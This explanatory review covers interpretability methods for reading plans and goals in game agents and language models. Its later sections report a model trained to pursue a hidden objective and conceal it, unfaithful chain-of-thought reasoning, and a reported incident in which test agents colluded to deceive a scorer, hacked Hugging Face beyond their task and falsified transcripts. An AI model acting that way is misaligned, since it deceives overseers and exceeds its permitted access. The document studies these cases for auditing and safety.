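They hypothesized that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, it would represent the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels came from 3,000 recorded games, because they depend on what the agent did later in the game.

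The main probe took only the 32 numbers at one square as input and had 160 weights. It did far better on 1,000 new games than a probe trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved it, which suggests that the network stores the information about a square at that square.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network computed. In some examples, a longer route replaced a direct one that was blocked. The researchers also made the agent wait for five steps at the start, and the predictions became more accurate during the wait. The board did not change in that time, so the improvement must have come from further computation.

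Next, they tried to change the plan. They used 200 levels in which one box could reach a target by a short or a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. The edit adds the probe's weights for a class to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the direction of the long route ("right" in one illustrated level) to the box's starting square at each step until the agent had pushed the box off it. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

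Edits to the third layer succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. In another 200 levels, the agent itself could take a short or a long route. Edits to the third layer made it take the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, but random vectors also did so in 27.8 per cent, with wide variation between vectors.

These edits are heavy-handed, and even an agent without a plan might avoid squares that its network keeps marking as "never". The decoded plan also switched to the long route, but this was almost certain to happen on the edited squares because the edit adds exactly what the probe detects. The switch on the rest of the long route, where the researchers had changed nothing, is better evidence.

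### Accurate probes that have little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a similar network on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They changed the activations just enough to raise a probe's score to a chosen level. The F1 score in the table is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms. The last column counts an edit as successful if it can produce any of the alternative moves without causing an obvious dead end.

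| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing what it reads hardly affects the agent, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to what the network uses. The low figure for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the 98.8 per cent success rate in Bush and colleagues' levels. This is probably because the information matters only when the agent walks without pushing a box, as it did on the routes in those levels.

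The probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of moves 50 steps in advance. A reflex that selects only the next move would not need such information. The state of the plan also seems to affect when the agent acts. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plans had an F1 score of about 51 at the start of these circles, compared with about 68 at comparable moments in other games, and they improved faster during the circles. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent apparently walks in circles to gain time to compute.

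A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that they could read this network's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels, where a channel is one of a layer's 32 stored numbers across every square of the board. In 59 of them, high activation on a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the memory in these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

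The weights between the channels show how the network builds a route. Some of them extend a route by one square, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along the route and erase it. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

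The 2024 study looked for a mechanism in the network for comparing plans, found none, and tentatively concluded that the network does not search. The later study found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. Failing to find something with a probe is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict behaviour in new conditions, which is harder to explain by a mere correlation. The network favours whichever route connects box and target first, rather than measuring route length, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, after which an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

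The paper concludes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, an AI that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning, and that it has a learned value function. The evidence that the agent builds and selects routes is strong. The claim about a value function is less well supported, because the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step, which a value function should include.

Memory between steps seems to help in *Sokoban* more generally. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares agents with and without this memory on similar computing budgets. The best agent with memory used four layers and scored higher than the best agent without it, which used eight. One would expect this if an agent with memory can keep a plan instead of rebuilding it at every step, but scores alone can't show that it does.

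### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally searches through many continuations, but they studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass. It has 109 million weights in 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between the squares.

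"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move.

For activation patching, the researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference would involve more than simple patterns. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this at the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average,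 equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe that compares the activations of two squares predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, versus 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

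The square h4 might matter because the network computes what a rook there would do, or only because of a familiar pattern already on the board. A test by Jenner and colleagues bears on this. Some attention heads link squares that a rook could move between, and others do the same for knights or bishops. Blocking information from the third move's square in the heads for the piece that will land there lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes what a rook on h4 would do before any rook is there.

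However, the puzzles are far from typical positions. The selection favoured sacrifices, and the results were weaker when the opponent's reply was not a capture on the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports that this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

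### When the network finds a move and plays another

A network can represent a good line of play without following it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took Leela's activations after each layer and passed them to the output stage while cancelling the contributions of the remaining layers. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

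The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, which the network failed to solve, and on those it solved. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play in the late layers overrides the solution. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. But with the same change, it also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. Since 87.3 per cent of the overridden solutions involve a sacrifice, favouring riskier play might help even if it does not restore the line of play the network had found.

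Whatever the cause, anyone who read the plan from the middle layers would have predicted the wrong move. The decoded line also does not show the expected outcome of the move played, because it follows from a move that the network rejected.

### Does an activation that steers an agent encode its goal?

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside a policy is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed towards the top-right corner. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the fork where the two paths separate, predicted which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared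 with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were visibly active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

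They then set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these activations goal representations. The edit does more than trigger a fixed movement, because reaching the marked place requires different turns in different mazes. But the activations may only encode where the cheese is. Stimulating the part of the delivery robot's network that detects the blue poster might make the robot turn left, but this would not show that the robot's goal is to reach the poster.

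Another of their experiments supports this simpler reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent seek the cheese less, often as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector did not change how much the agent sought cheese. If the vector encoded how strongly the agent pursues cheese, one might expect adding it to increase the pursuit, unless the pursuit was already at its strongest.

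A better test would change what the agent pursues without changing what it detects. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would suit this test. They contain a goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and sometimes a second object that earns no reward. Suppose editing an activation sent the agent to the second object, while probes showed that the network still detected both objects correctly. If the agent also found its way there from new starting points, that activation would be a much better candidate for a goal.

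### What the operators would have to guess

The *Sokoban* studies use activations, so they avoid the ambiguity that Yau and colleagues found in Q-values. When two routes are equally good, the path channels show which one the network selects. The studies need only a finished network and recordings of its play, whereas a belief map requires the supplier to record data during training.

Wrong expectations are harder to recover. The *Sokoban* probes were trained on what the agent later did, and the chess probe on solutions to puzzles that the network had solved. Neither source would provide labels for a wrong expectation like the blackjack player's overestimate of the risk of going bust. The routes that the *Sokoban* agent considered and then dropped are the best evidence that a probe can also decode a future that never happens.

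Each study also depended on a good guess about what to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed that the plan consists of directions stored at squares, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that future moves are stored at the squares where pieces land. The boards in both games made these guesses natural. Mini and colleagues knew that the cheese mattered and looked for channels that followed it. Even the study that read the channels directly had to compare them with known movements, and it left 21 of the 96 without a label. A probe trained to tell the ramp from the lift won't reveal that the robot is heading for the charging dock.

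There may also be no plan to find. The ramp and the lift are equally fast, so at the junction the robot only has to choose left over right. If it has no memory, it chooses again at every step, and its training doesn't reward the network for representing the rest of the route in advance. If it has a memory, the operators could edit that memory at the junction until the probe's prediction changes from "lift" to "ramp". They would then have to check that the robot still turns left and see which route it takes.

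## Do the methods work on language models trained by reinforcement?

The agents discussed so far choose among a few moves on a screen or a board. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and each action is a token, which is a word or part of one. The logits determine how probable each possible next token is. Each token the model outputs becomes part of the next state. Some models can also call tools, for instance to run a program. A complete tool call is also an action, and the tool's output, which the model doesn't control, becomes part of the next state.

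Developers first train a language model to predict existing text, then use reinforcement learning to make rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from an automatic scorer or from a learned reward function, called a reward model.

Suppose a language model directs the delivery robot. Given the input "Parcel for room 12. Sign: rooms 10 to 14, left. Poster: blue.", the model outputs "left". The attribution question is now which earlier tokens the logit of "left" depended on. With longer responses, the analyst also has to choose which token to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model refused a request, they applied attribution to the word "I", because its refusals very often start with that word. An explanation of a later word in the same sentence might be mostly about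 grammar.

### Relevance in an attention layer

Most large language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For the current token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query. For each token it can draw on, it computes a key and a value. The match between query and key gives each of those tokens a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

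$$A = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and $A$ contains the attention weights.

The original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assume that weights stay fixed after training, but attention weights depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives this as one reason why total relevance changes from layer to layer in transformers. The other reason is that transformers repeatedly normalise activations, dividing them by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the inputs to a normalisation step leaves its output almost unchanged. Gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to roughly zero instead of the output, and nearly all the relevance goes to a constant term that belongs to no input.

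An earlier method, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation step as constants. Relevance then flows only through the values, which shows what information the layer passed on but not why it attended to that token. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the treatment of normalisation but also send relevance through the attention weights. Each term of $AV$ is a product of a weight and a value, and the product is zero if either factor is zero. Shapley values with a baseline of zero therefore give each factor half. For the weight $A_{ji}$, this leads to

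$$R_{ji} = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

where $R_{jp}$ is the relevance of the output $O_{jp}$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the scores $x_i$:

$$R_i = x_i \Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the softmax output for token $i$ and $R'_i$ is its relevance.

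Suppose "sign" has a score of 1.1 and "poster" a score of 0, so the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are 4 and 0, the output is 3. Conservative propagation gives all 3 to the value of "sign". AttnLRP gives 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the attention weight. The softmax rule then passes 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, of the attention weight's share to the score, and AttnLRP splits this equally between the query and the key. The remaining 1.09 is assigned to no token, because the softmax would give "sign" a weight of one half even if both scores were zero. If both values were 4, the output would be 4 for any attention weights, and the rule would correctly give both scores no relevance.

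Achtibat and colleagues derive all these rules from Taylor expansions. But they expand the softmax around the actual input and the normalisation step around zero, and they treat the leftover constant differently in the two cases. Sixt and Landgraf objected that a free choice of root points can justify almost any explanation. That objection still applies here, so the case for the rules depends on tests.

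### Do the scores find the tokens that matter?

The main test is a version of pixel-flipping. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a baseline value, starting with the most relevant tokens in one run and the least relevant in another. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the area between the two confidence curves is large. They also tested whether the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer when a model answered questions about a passage. The table shows some of the results. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and the gradient-weighted version makes them specific to one output.

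| Method | Film reviews (LLaMa 2) | Next word (LLaMa 2) | Answer found (Mixtral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| Conservative propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Attention rollout, which uses attention weights as an explanation, ranked tokens worse than chance on both LLaMa tasks. AttnLRP did much better than conservative propagation on Mixtral, which has extra softmax layers that route tokens to different parts of the network. On Flan-T5, which lacks those layers, the difference was only 94 against 91 per cent. For an image classifier, most of the improvement came from a different LRP rule in the ordinary layers. That rule raised the score of conservative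 propagation from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the same rule.

The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the passage containing the answer. Achtibat and colleagues concede that this assumption is not quite accurate. None of the tests involves a decision such as refusing a request or calling a tool.

Later work has extended the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that they should also assign relevance to each token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that software records as the network runs, so LRP does not need a separate version for each architecture. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the effect of leaving out single tokens, the removal method applied to text.

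LRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model the text "Ice bears live in the", which it would normally continue with "Arctic". One highly relevant neuron was most active on sentences about cold weather. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". *RelP* (2025) uses LRP rules to estimate the effect of patching activations, because the gradients normally used for such estimates are unreliable in large networks.

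### Tracing the steps between input and output

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of relevant neurons can be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore analyse a replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. They train a separate network to reproduce the output of the model's ordinary layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature based on the texts that activate it. For each prompt, they copy the original model's attention weights and add error terms to make up the remaining difference.

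They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their influences as arrows. The researchers remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying the name of a capital to raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well.

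The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model output something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". A heatmap over the prompt could have marked "Dallas" and "capital", but not the intermediate step, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

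Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the editing procedure holds the early layers at their altered values, which guarantees that some internal effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The graphs also can't show why the model attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention a few months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

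Attribution graphs can also reveal part of an expected outcome. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model misses some plans.

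### A goal that training put there

A model could learn both to route through Texas and to plan rhymes just by predicting text. To study a goal strengthened by reinforcement, Lindsey and colleagues used a model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to have a particular objective. The training data included descriptions of a fictional study that listed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model, partly by reinforcement, to act on some of these biases. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so that it would not reveal its objective when asked.

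They held back other biases from this part of the training. According to the fictional study, reward models also like poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model wrote such verses more often as training went on, although nobody rewarded it for them. It also began to act on new biases described in a prompt. Testing the model on these biases serves the same purpose as moving the robot's charging dock. A model that had learned only a set of habits would put chocolate in recipes but have no reason to add these verses, whereas a model that tries to please reward models would do both.

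Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active on text about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the topic, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversational format. Five similar features showed the same contrast to varying degrees. Suppressing these features lowered the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another example, the model listed law schools and then urged the user either to call the emergency services if they saw a crime or to vote. Of 50 sampled responses, 42 per cent ended with the advice about emergency services and 56 per cent with the advice to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these shares to 6 and 0 per cent.

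Chocolate, which the model had been rewarded for, worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate" mainly because ordinary cooking features now promoted that word directly. The bias features contributed less, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph could therefore separate the part of the answer that came from habit from the part that came from something more like a goal.

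This is better evidence of a goal than the edits to the maze agent, because the features affect several behaviours that have only the supposed goal in common. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective. An auditor who didn't would have to notice that an obscure feature about reward models was active in a conversation about soup, and guess why. They warn that there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

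Marks and colleagues also had four groups of people investigate the model in an auditing game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a similar model so that others could test auditing techniques on it. A technique that works on one planted objective may fail on others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They varied how they implanted the behaviours and trained the models not to confess. The researchers know the correct answer in advance, as with the shapes that Yona and Greenfeld added to digits. The benchmark can't show how often training produces hidden objectives that nobody intended.

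### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A model that conceals an objective may still represent it in a form that it could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) looks for such representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each input. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, but the lens starts from the model's own vocabulary, so the auditor has less to guess in advance.

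Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory about which information in the brain becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison and locates the representations in a band of intermediate layers. Most of the processing lies outside this workspace, which matters more for questions of intent. The soup example suggests that an auditor could miss a direct connection there from cooking features to "chocolate", which need not involve any concept of a reward model that the language model could express.

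### Written reasoning as testimony

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought can state the model's evidence, expected outcome and goal in plain words. But the policy produces this text as a series of actions, so the text can be wrong about how the policy reached its answer.

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, and its explanation described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In the attribution graph, however, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and the two together gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to imitate the explanations of addition in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

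They also compared the model's written reasoning with the graph on harder problems. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In a third case, the user asked for five times that cosine and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but in the graph the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5.

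The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggestion. For the cosine, the model's reasoning always ended at the answer the user suggested. For the square root, it reached the correct answer every time. An operator can run this kind of test without access to the network, provided they suspect what the answer really depends on.

These results show that written reasoning can misrepresent a calculation, but not how often it does. They come from a few artificial prompts on a model released in 2024, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. Written reasoning is probably more reliable on long tasks, where a model must write down intermediate results to use them later. It is less reliable if training has penalised the model for mentioning something, as with the model that concealed its interest in reward models.

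### Inferring a motive after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early account that they had done so to steal solutions to the test. The evaluation organisation METR then examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

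The two accounts agree on what the agents did but differ on what the agents expected to gain. Three investigators spent six days on the question, relying mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Several things support METR's reading. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were already confident that the tasks were impossible, so a genuine solution would have been little use to them. The attack also grew out of a days-long joint effort to deceive the scorer. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they believed it would help that effort and were generally inclined to help other agents.

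The agents also wrote in their reasoning that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, and much of their work was aimed at this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented one. A simulation would not have shown this expectation, and a probe would have needed labels for it.

METR found that agents showed great interest in altering the record of their actions but seemingly not their reasoning. It suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning. The record of actions was slightly less reliable, since about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified tool results, all on a small scale.

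The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify transcripts, although some of the agents in the test ran on that model. The results also depended on how the question was worded. One classification found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering gave about 50 per cent. METR's count of the agents is therefore better supported than its account of their motive, which it qualifies with "seemed" and "primarily".

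One could check that account by adapting the guarantee test from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, giving new agents a full description of the scorer and seeing whether they still attacked. If they did, learning about the scorer would not have been their main reason. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model involved because it couldn't query that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour.
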